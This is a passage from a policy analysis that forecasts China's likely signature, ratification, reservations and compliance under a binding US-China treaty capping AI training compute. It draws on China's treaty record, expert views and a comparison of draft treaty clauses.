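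The two governments put a similar point in writing in November 2024, after Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima. Both sides' published accounts of the meeting recorded that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a political statement, not a treaty, but each government could quote the other's words back to it. The understanding that Bessent described covers far more decisions and has no agreed wording, so it could mean that a person must approve every strike, or only that a commander must switch the system on.

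## What does the record predict for a binding AI treaty?

The treaty considered here would limit how states and companies develop or use the most advanced AI, provide a way to check compliance and include a dispute settlement clause. Governments have not begun negotiating one, but private drafts show what it might contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training, measured in FLOP (the arithmetic operations that computers carry out during training). The parties would verify the cap by tracking AI chips. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. This section assumes that the final text also sends unsettled disputes to arbitration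 and then to the ICJ, and lets states opt out of this procedure.

The forecast covers whether China would sign, whether and how soon it would ratify, whether it would enter a reservation to the dispute settlement clause, and whether it would keep to the treaty's limits while it had signed but not ratified. It assumes that governments finish a text, which they may never do.

### How few cases there are

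A simple formula for forecasting from a short record is (s+1)/(n+2), where n is the number of treaties China has signed and s is the number of those it has ratified. The formula adds two imaginary signed treaties to the record, one that China ratified and one that it didn't. With no cases it gives one half, and with two ratifications out of two it gives three quarters instead of certainty.

Leaving out accessions and agreements with a single partner, China has signed ten of the arms control treaties or sets of protocols on its government's lists and ratified all but one, the CTBT. These cases come mainly from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *List of Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Treaties that China has Joined* (2008). An updated list, in the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), still includes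 the CTBT among treaties China has "joined".

China has signed eight human rights treaties and ratified seven of them. Four of the eight are the two covenants and the conventions on women and torture. The other four are the conventions on children and disability and two protocols on children, whose dates are in a table from the UN Human Rights Council.

China has ratified nine of the 13 treaties in the technical and organisational group. These are the treaties on climate change, biodiversity, persistent organic pollutants, the law of the sea and the high seas, the Paris Agreement, and the agreements founding the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, the mediation organisation in Hong Kong and WAICO. China has not ratified the four treaties on fish stocks, state immunity, choice of court and mediated settlements.

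The fourth row of the table covers two treaties from the arms control group, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the CTBT. They are the only ones in that group that both limit what China itself may build or test and provide for international inspection.

| Group | Signed | Ratified | Estimate | Plausible range | Estimate for ratifying within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | 10 | 9 | 10/12 = 83% | 64–97% | 8/12 = 67% |
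| Human rights | 8 | 7 | 8/10 = 80% | 57–96% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Technical and organisational | 13 | 9 | 10/15 = 67% | 46–85% | 9/15 = 60% |
| Limits on China's own weapons, with inspection | 2 | 1 | 2/4 = 50% | 14–86% | 2/4 = 50% |

The plausible range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true rate, if every rate was equally likely before the first case.

The estimate for arms control is too high. Four of the ten cases are protocols in which China promised not to use nuclear weapons against countries in a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which required little change because it already had a policy of never using them first. The estimate for technical treaties is too low, because the group includes nearly all of China's old unratified signatures but only some of the treaties it has ratified. The true ratification rate for technical treaties is probably the highest of any group.

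An AI treaty with real limits would most resemble the treaties in the last row. That row has only two cases, so the true rate could be almost anything. A treaty that only set up an organisation to share safety research would belong in the third row.

### The four forecasts, strongest first

| Forecast | Chance | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China reserves against the dispute clause, if it joins and the treaty allows this | About 95% | 29 clauses it could decline, of which it declined 26 |
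| China signs a text that it negotiated with the United States | About 75% | Two close cases, both signed |
| China ratifies within five years of signing | About 40% | Two close cases, one ratified |
| China keeps to the limits while only a signatory | Depends on US restraint | One close case |

**Reservation.** China declined the clause in all 21 of the crime, security and human rights treaties counted, so the formula gives a 96 percent chance (22/23) that it would decline the clause in an AI treaty. Including the technical treaties lowers the chance to 87 percent (27/31). This estimate rests on more cases than any other in the forecast.

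**Signature.** China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention and the CTBT on the day each opened. That record of two out of two gives an estimated 75 percent chance that China would sign an AI treaty, but only if it had helped to write it. China abstained on the UN mandate for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons and stayed away from the talks, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, and it has not signed. For an AI treaty written by the United States and its allies alone, the chance is probably below 10 percent. Taking part in the talks does not guarantee a signature either, since China helped to negotiate the Rome Statute and then voted against it.

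**Ratification.** China's two well-known failures to ratify had different causes. It has mainly waited for the United States to ratify the CTBT, while the ICCPR conflicts with Chinese law. The two cases therefore don't show a single habit, and an AI treaty might share either cause, both or neither. The 40 percent figure is a judgement that starts from the 50 percent in the last row of the first table and is lowered because the United States might not ratify.

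**Compliance before ratification.** A signatory has only a narrow legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It could probably go on building data centres, but training a model far above the cap might well breach that duty, because the result couldn't be undone. The closest precedent is encouraging, since China has apparently not tested a nuclear weapon since 1996, although the United States alleges that it has. But the other recognised nuclear powers had also stopped testing, and seismometers abroad can detect all but small explosions. They can't detect training runs, so until a verification system was working, China and other states would have much less evidence of what each other was doing.

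### What should move the forecast

Whether the United States ratifies should change the estimate most. Suppose China has a 65 percent chance of ratifying within five years if the United States does so and a 25 percent chance if it does not, and that the chance of American ratification is 40 percent. China's overall chance is then 0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 25, or 41 percent. For someone who thinks the Senate will never approve such a treaty, the estimate is 25 percent.

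China sometimes joins treaties without the United States. As Wu notes, it voted to join the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, although the United States had never ratified it and President Trump had vowed to leave. But that treaty required little of China, and joining it made Washington look bad. A cap on AI that bound China but not American companies would not offer China such favorable terms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes more generally that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same.

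The American position is hard to predict. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that Trump wrote on 14 September 2026 that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. By November he was talking of "joint guardrails" with Xi. Senators are not split strictly along party lines. In interviews with Semafor, the Republican James Lankford favoured talks that might lead to "some kind of international agreement", while the Democrat Richard Blumenthal doubted that China could be trusted.

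The second condition is how much the treaty would hold back Chinese AI development, which depends on where it sets its limit. A cap well above anything Chinese companies can train would restrain the Americans first and let China catch up. A cap that kept existing models in service but stopped new ones would freeze the American lead, and Chinese commentators already suspect this outcome. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), experts told the state-run Global Times that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown share the aim of containing China. Any limit that slowed China's AI industry would also have opponents at home. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) puts the core of the country's "intelligent economy" at more than 1 trillion yuan (about $139 billion) and its users of generative AI at over 600 million.

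Intrusive inspection makes China less likely to ratify a treaty, but China has accepted some inspections. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared at the time that it had once run a small offensive chemical weapons programme, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Overview*. It also has a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, though as a recognised nuclear power it chose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. This suggests China could accept inspections whose scope it can define in advance.

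Such checks are hard to design for AI. An article in War on the Rocks, a security magazine, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. It argues that each additional assurance of compliance may expose strategically valuable information, while shielding that information leaves compliance in doubt. Better analysis tools make it easier to detect cheating, but also to infer secrets.

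China's role in drafting a treaty matters more for whether it signs than for whether it ratifies. China took part in the talks on the high seas agreement from their start in 2004, according to The Star's *China deposits with UN its instrument of ratification* (2025), and later signed and ratified it. But China also took part in the CTBT talks from start to finish and has not ratified that treaty, so taking part does not guarantee ratification.

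Chinese law looks like a smaller obstacle to an AI treaty than it was to the ICCPR. China already requires companies to register and test AI models, and Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls its AI rules the world's most extensive and detailed. A treaty requiring governments to test dangerous models would extend what Chinese regulators do now. Foreign inspections could still conflict with China's laws on state secrets and data exports, but China could amend those laws without weakening the Party's hold on power.

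### What specialists expect

None of the specialists below predicts that China will soon accept binding limits. They disagree about whether it might do so later and about what other governments should do in the meantime.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the US National Security Council under President Biden, expects China to refuse any meaningful limit on AI for as long as it thinks it can catch up, and probably to break one if it agreed. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, he argues that China cares more about falling further behind than about dangerous models. He points to the 2024 talks in Geneva, where the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about controls on chip exports. He says Chinese strategists regard arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages,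 and that China has never had a shock like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which led to two US-Soviet agreements within nine months. He recommends tightening export controls until China fears American AI enough to want limits on it.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, also starts from the fact that China is behind, but argues that China therefore gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. McGuire expects China to stay out of a treaty with real limits, while the institute's argument implies that China would welcome one. Both expect China to cheat, but the record gives little support for this. McGuire asserts that China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments but gives no examples, and the most relevant accusation, that it conducted a nuclear test in 2020, is unconfirmed.

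The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* focuses less on China's character. It says arms treaties fail when a party withdraws, as Japan did from the naval treaty of 1922, or stays in and secretly violates the terms. Because AI commitments are hard to verify and easy to break, the free-market think tank advises Washington to talk but sign nothing. The same reasoning would apply to an American government tempted to cheat.

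Peter Salib, an American law professor, thinks a deal is possible on some terms. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argues that China will not agree to a slower pace that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual deal. Pressure has influenced China's treaty choices before, when it accepted compulsory dispute settlement as a condition of joining the WTO. But China gained WTO membership in return, a large benefit of a kind that a threat alone would not offer.

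Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, takes a middle position. He wrote in July 2026 that binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably not possible yet, and recommended "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two exchange methods for testing models. In November, he and Zhuang (2026) reported in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that Chinese technical and policy circles were sceptical of a slowdown but not set against it. Official attacks on Dario Amodei's September essay focused on its statements about China and said little about the slowdown itself. In conversation, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed interest in slowing development as one response to growing risks. Such conversations don't show what the leadership thinks, but outsiders have few better sources.

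The more hopeful writers rely mainly on what Chinese leaders and scientists have said. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's July speech, which called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". It also cites Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, two senior scientists in China's AI safety institute who have warned that advanced AI could threaten human existence. These statements are good evidence that the subject has reached China's top leaders. But the officials in MIRI's collection accept only one specific limit, Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and none of them accepts foreign inspection. MIRI also has an interest in finding hopeful evidence, because it is promoting a treaty. Two weeks after Xi's speech, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned that too much regulation would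 "stifle innovation", according to China Daily (2026).

Singer (2026), also at Carnegie, argued in May that 2026 was a much better time for talks than 2024. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* accepts that Beijing may use talks as cover for complaints about export controls, but sees a small but real chance of an early agreement on biological weapons, for example on screening orders for synthetic DNA. That would serve both governments, since neither wants terrorists to have such weapons. It would also place very little burden on Chinese AI companies and be far less restrictive than a cap on training.

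### Is the past a fair guide?

One objection is that AI is unlike anything in the record. Governments own warheads, which have one use, whereas private companies train AI models that millions of customers use. The National Institute for Public Policy calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap.

This objection barely weakens the forecast about the dispute clause. China has declined such clauses in treaties on hijacking, nuclear material and weather stations, so the technology seems to make little difference. The objection does weaken the forecasts on ratification and compliance, where it matters how much China would give up by restraining itself. A cap on training could also become obsolete before China ratified it, since China took more than four years to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. But an alarming accident might make every government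 move faster than the record suggests.

Another objection is that China's leadership and power have changed since the 1990s. The two closest cases do both date from that decade, but this is partly because governments made few treaties with independent verification afterwards. Uppsala University (2026) counted 17 new agreements of this kind in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. China under Xi has therefore had little opportunity to accept or refuse one.

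China still declines dispute clauses under Xi. It declined the one in the firearms protocol in 2023, in a one-sentence reservation published by the United Nations. The change of leadership could make ratification more or less likely. A stronger China has less need to sign treaties to please Western governments, as it did with the ICCPR. But Xi can get a treaty through the legislature within weeks when he wants it, as with the convention on mediation that China signed on 30 May 2025 and, according to IOMed, had decided to ratify by June. China is also behind the United States in AI, much as it was in nuclear testing in 1996, when it faced a treaty that would lock in the gap. The fairest response to the objection that China has changed is to keep the central estimate for ratification and widen the range around it.

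### Early signs

Some signs could appear before any treaty exists, and others only after China has signed one.

- **Who attends the talks.** The White House said the new US-China dialogue would meet by November 2026, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A Chinese delegation led by technical experts or regulators would be a better sign than the diplomats of 2024.
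- **An agency with authority.** Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that at least eight Chinese bodies have a stake in AI risk but none is clearly empowered to evaluate the most advanced models. If Beijing gave one of them that job, it would have someone able to carry out a treaty.
- **Official language on verification.** American and Chinese researchers have begun to publish on the subject together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss how to turn safety goals into claims that each side can check. An official statement that outsiders may test a Chinese model would matter far more than such a paper.
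- **A domestic power to stop training.** A Chinese law that let regulators halt a training run on safety grounds would remove one legal obstacle and show that the leadership will accept the cost.
- **The statement at signature.** China announced both of its reservations to the torture convention when it signed, and used its CTBT declaration to object to the abuse of verification. A similar text on an AI treaty would show which articles might delay ratification.
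- **A public start to ratification.** Foreign Minister Wang Yi used a speech at the UN General Assembly to announce the domestic procedure for the firearms protocol, according to CGTN's *China initiates legal procedure of Firearms Protocol approval* (2022), 13 months before the Standing Committee voted. Promises to ratify "very soon", like those on the CTBT in 1999, have been a poorer guide.

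## How could an AI treaty be written with this record in mind?

China would almost certainly refuse to let the ICJ rule on disputes under an AI treaty. Drafters should consider how much they would lose without a compulsory clause before making concessions to get one. In arms control, such clauses have so far made little difference, since the ICJ has never found a state in breach of an arms control treaty.

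### What enforces arms control

Inspection comes first, because the parties cannot act on a breach they have not noticed. If an inspection or a government's own intelligence raises a doubt about compliance, the parties consult. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that receives a request for clarification has ten days to answer. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, can then set a deadline for correcting the problem. If the state misses it, the other parties can suspend its rights in the organisation and, for serious violations, recommend sanctions.

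In the most serious cases, the OPCW refers the matter to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions that bind every state. China can veto such sanctions, and in February 2017 it joined Russia in vetoing sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria. The United States also has a veto, so the Council will not punish either country for breaking an AI treaty.

A state can use the remaining remedies by itself. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows suspension in response to a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If one state's breach radically changes the position of all the others, as secret rearmament would, any other party may suspend its own obligations. Breaching a cap on AI training would probably have the same effect. A state can also withdraw. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces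 Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations that no court had ruled on. The main penalty for cheating is therefore that the other side stops holding back, which deters only a government that values that restraint.

### Chemical weapons inspections in China

China has accepted many inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no compulsory court. It had received 710 on-site inspections by March 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). A government white paper carried by China Daily reports 701 by the end of 2024, more than for any other party and about 25 a year since 1997. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial sites. In a statement to the OPCW, the Chinese government (2025) said it also pays over 20 percent of the organisation's budget. These are China's own figures, but OPCW inspectors made every visit, so a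 large exaggeration would be easy to expose.

Those were overwhelmingly visits under agreed procedures to sites the OPCW already knew about. The convention also allows challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to any site in another's territory, declared or not. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, can stop one. No party asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether China would open an undeclared site. Routine industry inspections have also fallen in number, and the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) called for restoring them to their former level of 241 a year.

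China has also pursued a complaint of its own without a court. Japan is obliged to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. By China's count, Japan has missed four deadlines, and the current plan runs out in 2027. In November 2026, China held an event on the delay at the OPCW's annual conference, attended by more than 100 representatives of over 40 countries, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The Chinese delegation complained that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22 percent.

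China cannot sue under the convention unless Japan agrees. Japan accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, but China cannot rely on that without accepting it too. A judgment might not achieve much anyway, because Japan accepts that it must destroy the weapons. The destruction work is short of money, staff and information about where the weapons are.

### Who decides what counts as a breach?

A court would be more useful where the parties disagree about the facts or about what a term means. Without an agreed judge, such disagreements stay political. In 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. China voted against, and its position has not changed. In October 2025 Ambassador Shen Jian opposed attribution work beyond the convention's mandate (Shen, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At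 the Thematic Debate*). *China’s Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) objected that votes were replacing consensus in the organisation.

An AI treaty would invite more of these disputes, because its central terms are technical and new. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, argues that numerical caps prevent disputes over wording, and cites the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But that limit led to a long dispute over measurement. In the 1980s the United States said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it, while seismologists disagreed about how to estimate a test's yield from the strength of its tremor. The treaty entered into force only in 1990,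 after the two governments had agreed on better measurements.

Counting FLOP, the arithmetic operations used in training, could go the same way. MIRI's draft and Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, both set their main cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, but they count operations differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while MIRI's draft uses either the 16-bit equivalent or the total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher.

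Developers could also argue about where one training run ends. Suppose a Chinese company uses 4 × 10²³ FLOP on trial runs to choose its settings, and 7 × 10²³ on the final model. Each figure is below the cap, but their total, 1.1 × 10²⁴, is above it. MIRI's definition treats large searches for settings as training, but doesn't specify whether to add them to the run they prepare for. American officials would probably want to add them and Chinese officials would not, and the two sides would switch positions if the company were American.

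If the United States then suspended the treaty for material breach, there would be no procedure for testing its claim. The Vienna Convention provides for non-binding conciliation in such cases, but China has excluded that article and the United States has never ratified the convention.

### The final clauses of three texts

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is the only one of the three texts compared here that governments negotiated, and they left out compulsory jurisdiction. Under Article 29, parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including through the Conference of the Parties (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 34 forbids all reservations except one for federal states.

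The convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states. But the Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories and a single ratification, by the EU, so at least four more are needed. In *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Rotenberg (2025), who took part in the drafting, expects the United States to strongly influence whether other non-member states join.

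China will probably stay out of the convention. Even after it enters into force, China could be invited only with the consent of every party. The dispute clause would not be the obstacle, and the convention already exempts national defence, national security activities and most research on unreleased systems.

The Council of Europe's AI convention has a provision that would suit China well. Each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway chose direct application, and Ukraine chose other measures. China has made choices of this kind before, as with the Stockholm Convention's annexes.

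MIRI's draft has no court either. A party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't resolve the complaint, it goes to an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, so China could block a finding against itself or a challenge inspection of a Chinese site. MIRI modelled these inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

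The draft is much harsher in other respects. Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, so an American official could stop a fairly small Chinese project. As a last resort, Article XII allows a party to use what MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against facilities developing superintelligence. The party needs credible evidence but no prior ruling, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. The lack of a judge matters far more here than in an ordinary arms treaty, because a dispute over how to count FLOP could end in an attack on a data centre.

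If China had negotiated this text, its record suggests that it would sign it and wait to ratify. It would have a founding seat and a veto, but would face inspections more intrusive than any it has accepted. The draft's closing articles contain no rule on reservations, so China might also try to exclude Article XII. They also don't specify how the treaty enters into force. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, every negotiating state would have to ratify, so any of them could block the treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that its writers are "not well-versed in international law", which may explain such gaps.

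Miotti's draft enters into force 60 days after the second ratification, so it could begin with two small countries that have no advanced AI, and without China. It also bans the possession and use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, including existing ones. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times that much. China would therefore have to give up models it already has. It did not join the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which would have required it to give up its arsenal.

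| Text | Disputes | Reservations | Entry into force | Notice to withdraw | China's likely course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Means of the parties' choice | Only for federal states | Five ratifications, three by member states | About three months | Stay out |
| MIRI draft | Council of the US and China, by consensus | No rule | No rule | 12 months, and removal of large chip clusters | Sign and wait |
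| Miotti draft | Means of the parties' choice | No rule | Two ratifications | Six months | Stay out |

China would not need a reservation to avoid the ICJ under any of the three. It would have other reasons to stay out or delay, so removing the Court from a treaty does not by itself get China to join.

### Options for handling disputes

An opt-in clause would let parties accept the ICJ's jurisdiction among themselves. China has not opted in under the climate or biodiversity conventions, so such a clause would probably never apply to it. A consent-based clause is a little more useful, since two governments may prefer an arbitrator's ruling to a long dispute over a minor issue. Under either clause, however, a state accused of serious cheating can refuse to appear.

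Drafters could recover part of what they lose by creating a technical panel that may answer only the questions listed in the treaty. It could determine how many FLOP a run used, or whether a group of chips was large enough that its owner had to declare it. It would not decide whether a state had broken the treaty or what should follow.

China already accepts panels with fixed timetables in its trade agreements. The list of questions an AI treaty panel could answer would have to exclude the status of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, much as the high seas agreement excludes territorial disputes. A narrow list would also leave gaps that a developer could exploit. China refused the torture convention's inquiry procedure, even though the experts only gather facts and make suggestions. It would be more likely to accept a panel that worked from records every party had agreed in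 advance to keep than one that gathered its own evidence.

A ban on reservations would probably not deter China from joining if the treaty has no compulsory court. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans reservations and has no such court, and China ratified it. Such a ban protects the most important articles, because no state can join while opting out of inspections. If the treaty has a compulsory court, however, the ban means China must either accept the court's jurisdiction or stay out. A compromise would be to ban all reservations except those to the dispute settlement clause.

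### Options for getting the treaty into force

Each of the 44 states on the test ban's list has a veto over whether the treaty takes effect. If each state on such a list had a 98 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41 percent. With only two named states, it would be 96 percent. An AI treaty with no list would avoid these vetoes, but it could take effect without the countries that build the most advanced AI. Naming only the United States and China, and requiring a modest number of other ratifications, would avoid most of both problems, though each of the two would keep a veto.

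China often takes years to ratify a treaty it has signed, and in that time a signatory may do almost anything short of defeating the treaty's purpose. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally before it enters into force, as Syria did with the Chemical Weapons Convention for a month in 2013. If an AI treaty provided for this, the training cap could start on the day of signing.

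But a state can end provisional application by telling the others that it does not intend to join. Legislatures may also resent obligations that begin before they have voted, and governments will remember the Yukos award against Russia, which rested on provisional application. It would be easier to start with duties that need no new law, such as notifying other parties of large training runs.

A simultaneous exchange of ratifications would address the problem that has held up the test ban treaty, where China has waited for the United States to ratify. Each government would complete its domestic approval, then hold its instrument of ratification until both could submit theirs on the same day, so that neither would be bound alone. The two governments did this with the Paris Agreement in Hangzhou in September 2016.

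The arrangement removes the fear of going first, but the US Senate would still have to consent. The forecast gives a 40 percent chance that the United States ratifies and a 65 percent chance that China follows if it does, so the chance that both are bound is 26 percent. The exchange also rules out China ratifying alone, which otherwise has a 15 percent chance. It would be worthwhile only if the guarantee made both governments more willing to ratify. If it raised the two figures to 50 and 80 percent, the chance that both were bound would rise to 40 percent.

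The two governments could instead make a bilateral agreement that needs no legislative vote, only the approval of the US president and China's State Council. This is the fastest option but also the weakest, because a later US president can withdraw, also without a legislative vote, as happened with the Paris Agreement.

It also works only for light commitments. American law generally requires a treaty or legislation before the president can limit US armaments in a militarily significant way, and a cap on private companies would probably need legislation too. In China, an agreement that conflicts with existing law has to go to the Standing Committee. An incident hotline or advance notice of training runs could take effect without approval from either legislature, but putting foreign inspectors in data centres probably could not. An agreement between only two countries would also not be enough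 for long, since MIRI's draft estimates that if the United States and China stopped alone, the next-closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

### One treaty in three versions

Suppose the United States and China negotiate a treaty that caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and requires regular inspections. The treaty could give the ICJ compulsory jurisdiction and forbid reservations, give it compulsory jurisdiction but allow reservations, or create a consultation body and allow arbitration only when both countries consent. Later, American analysts suspect that a Chinese company has done a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size takes about a week on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working at half their rated speed.

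Under the compulsory version, the United States could sue and ask for an interim order. The Court took about ten weeks to issue one in The Gambia's case against Myanmar, and the Chinese model would be finished long before then. The judges could still order China not to use it, and their finding would carry weight with other governments. But China would probably not join, since it has declined every compulsory clause it could in a security treaty. The United States might not join either, since it opted out of the ICJ in the crime conventions.

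If the treaty allowed reservations, China would probably opt out of the dispute settlement clause. The United States could then not sue China, and because reservations are reciprocal, China could not sue the United States either. Other parties could still use the Court against each other, though few of them train models of this size.

Under the consultation version, China would have to explain itself within days, and a technical panel could examine the company's records. Arbitration would follow only if both governments wanted it. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the United States could suspend the treaty. Once a week-long run had begun, only inspectors or monitoring equipment already at the site could stop it, whichever version the treaty used.

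| Version | Chance that China ratifies within five years | Chance that China ratifies and others can sue it | China's likely course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory ICJ clause, no reservations | 10% | 10% | Stay out, or sign and wait |
| Same clause, reservations allowed | 40% | 2% | Sign and wait; if it joins, with a reservation |
| Consultation and consent-based arbitration | 40–45% | None without its agreement at the time | Sign and wait; if it joins, in full |

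The 40 percent chance that China ratifies comes from the forecast. If China did ratify, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance that it did so without a reservation, so the overall chance of ratification without a reservation is about 2 percent. The 10 percent figure is a judgement, because China has never faced exactly this choice in an arms control treaty.

On these numbers, forbidding reservations to the ICJ clause adds eight percentage points to the chance that other countries can sue China, but takes 30 points off the chance that the cap binds China. Someone who gives more weight to China's acceptance of compulsory rulings at the WTO might raise the chance that China joins a treaty forbidding such reservations from 10 percent to 20, which would make the gain 18 points and the loss 20. Even then, forbidding them wouldn't be worth it, because the Court takes much longer to rule than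 a training run takes to finish.

Of the other two versions, the one with consultation is slightly better because it lets drafters forbid all reservations, which protects the inspection articles. The version that allows reservations keeps the ICJ clause in place for a later Chinese government that might want it, as Gorbachev's government did in 1989. Drafters could get the same benefit by adding an opt-in ICJ clause to the consultation version.
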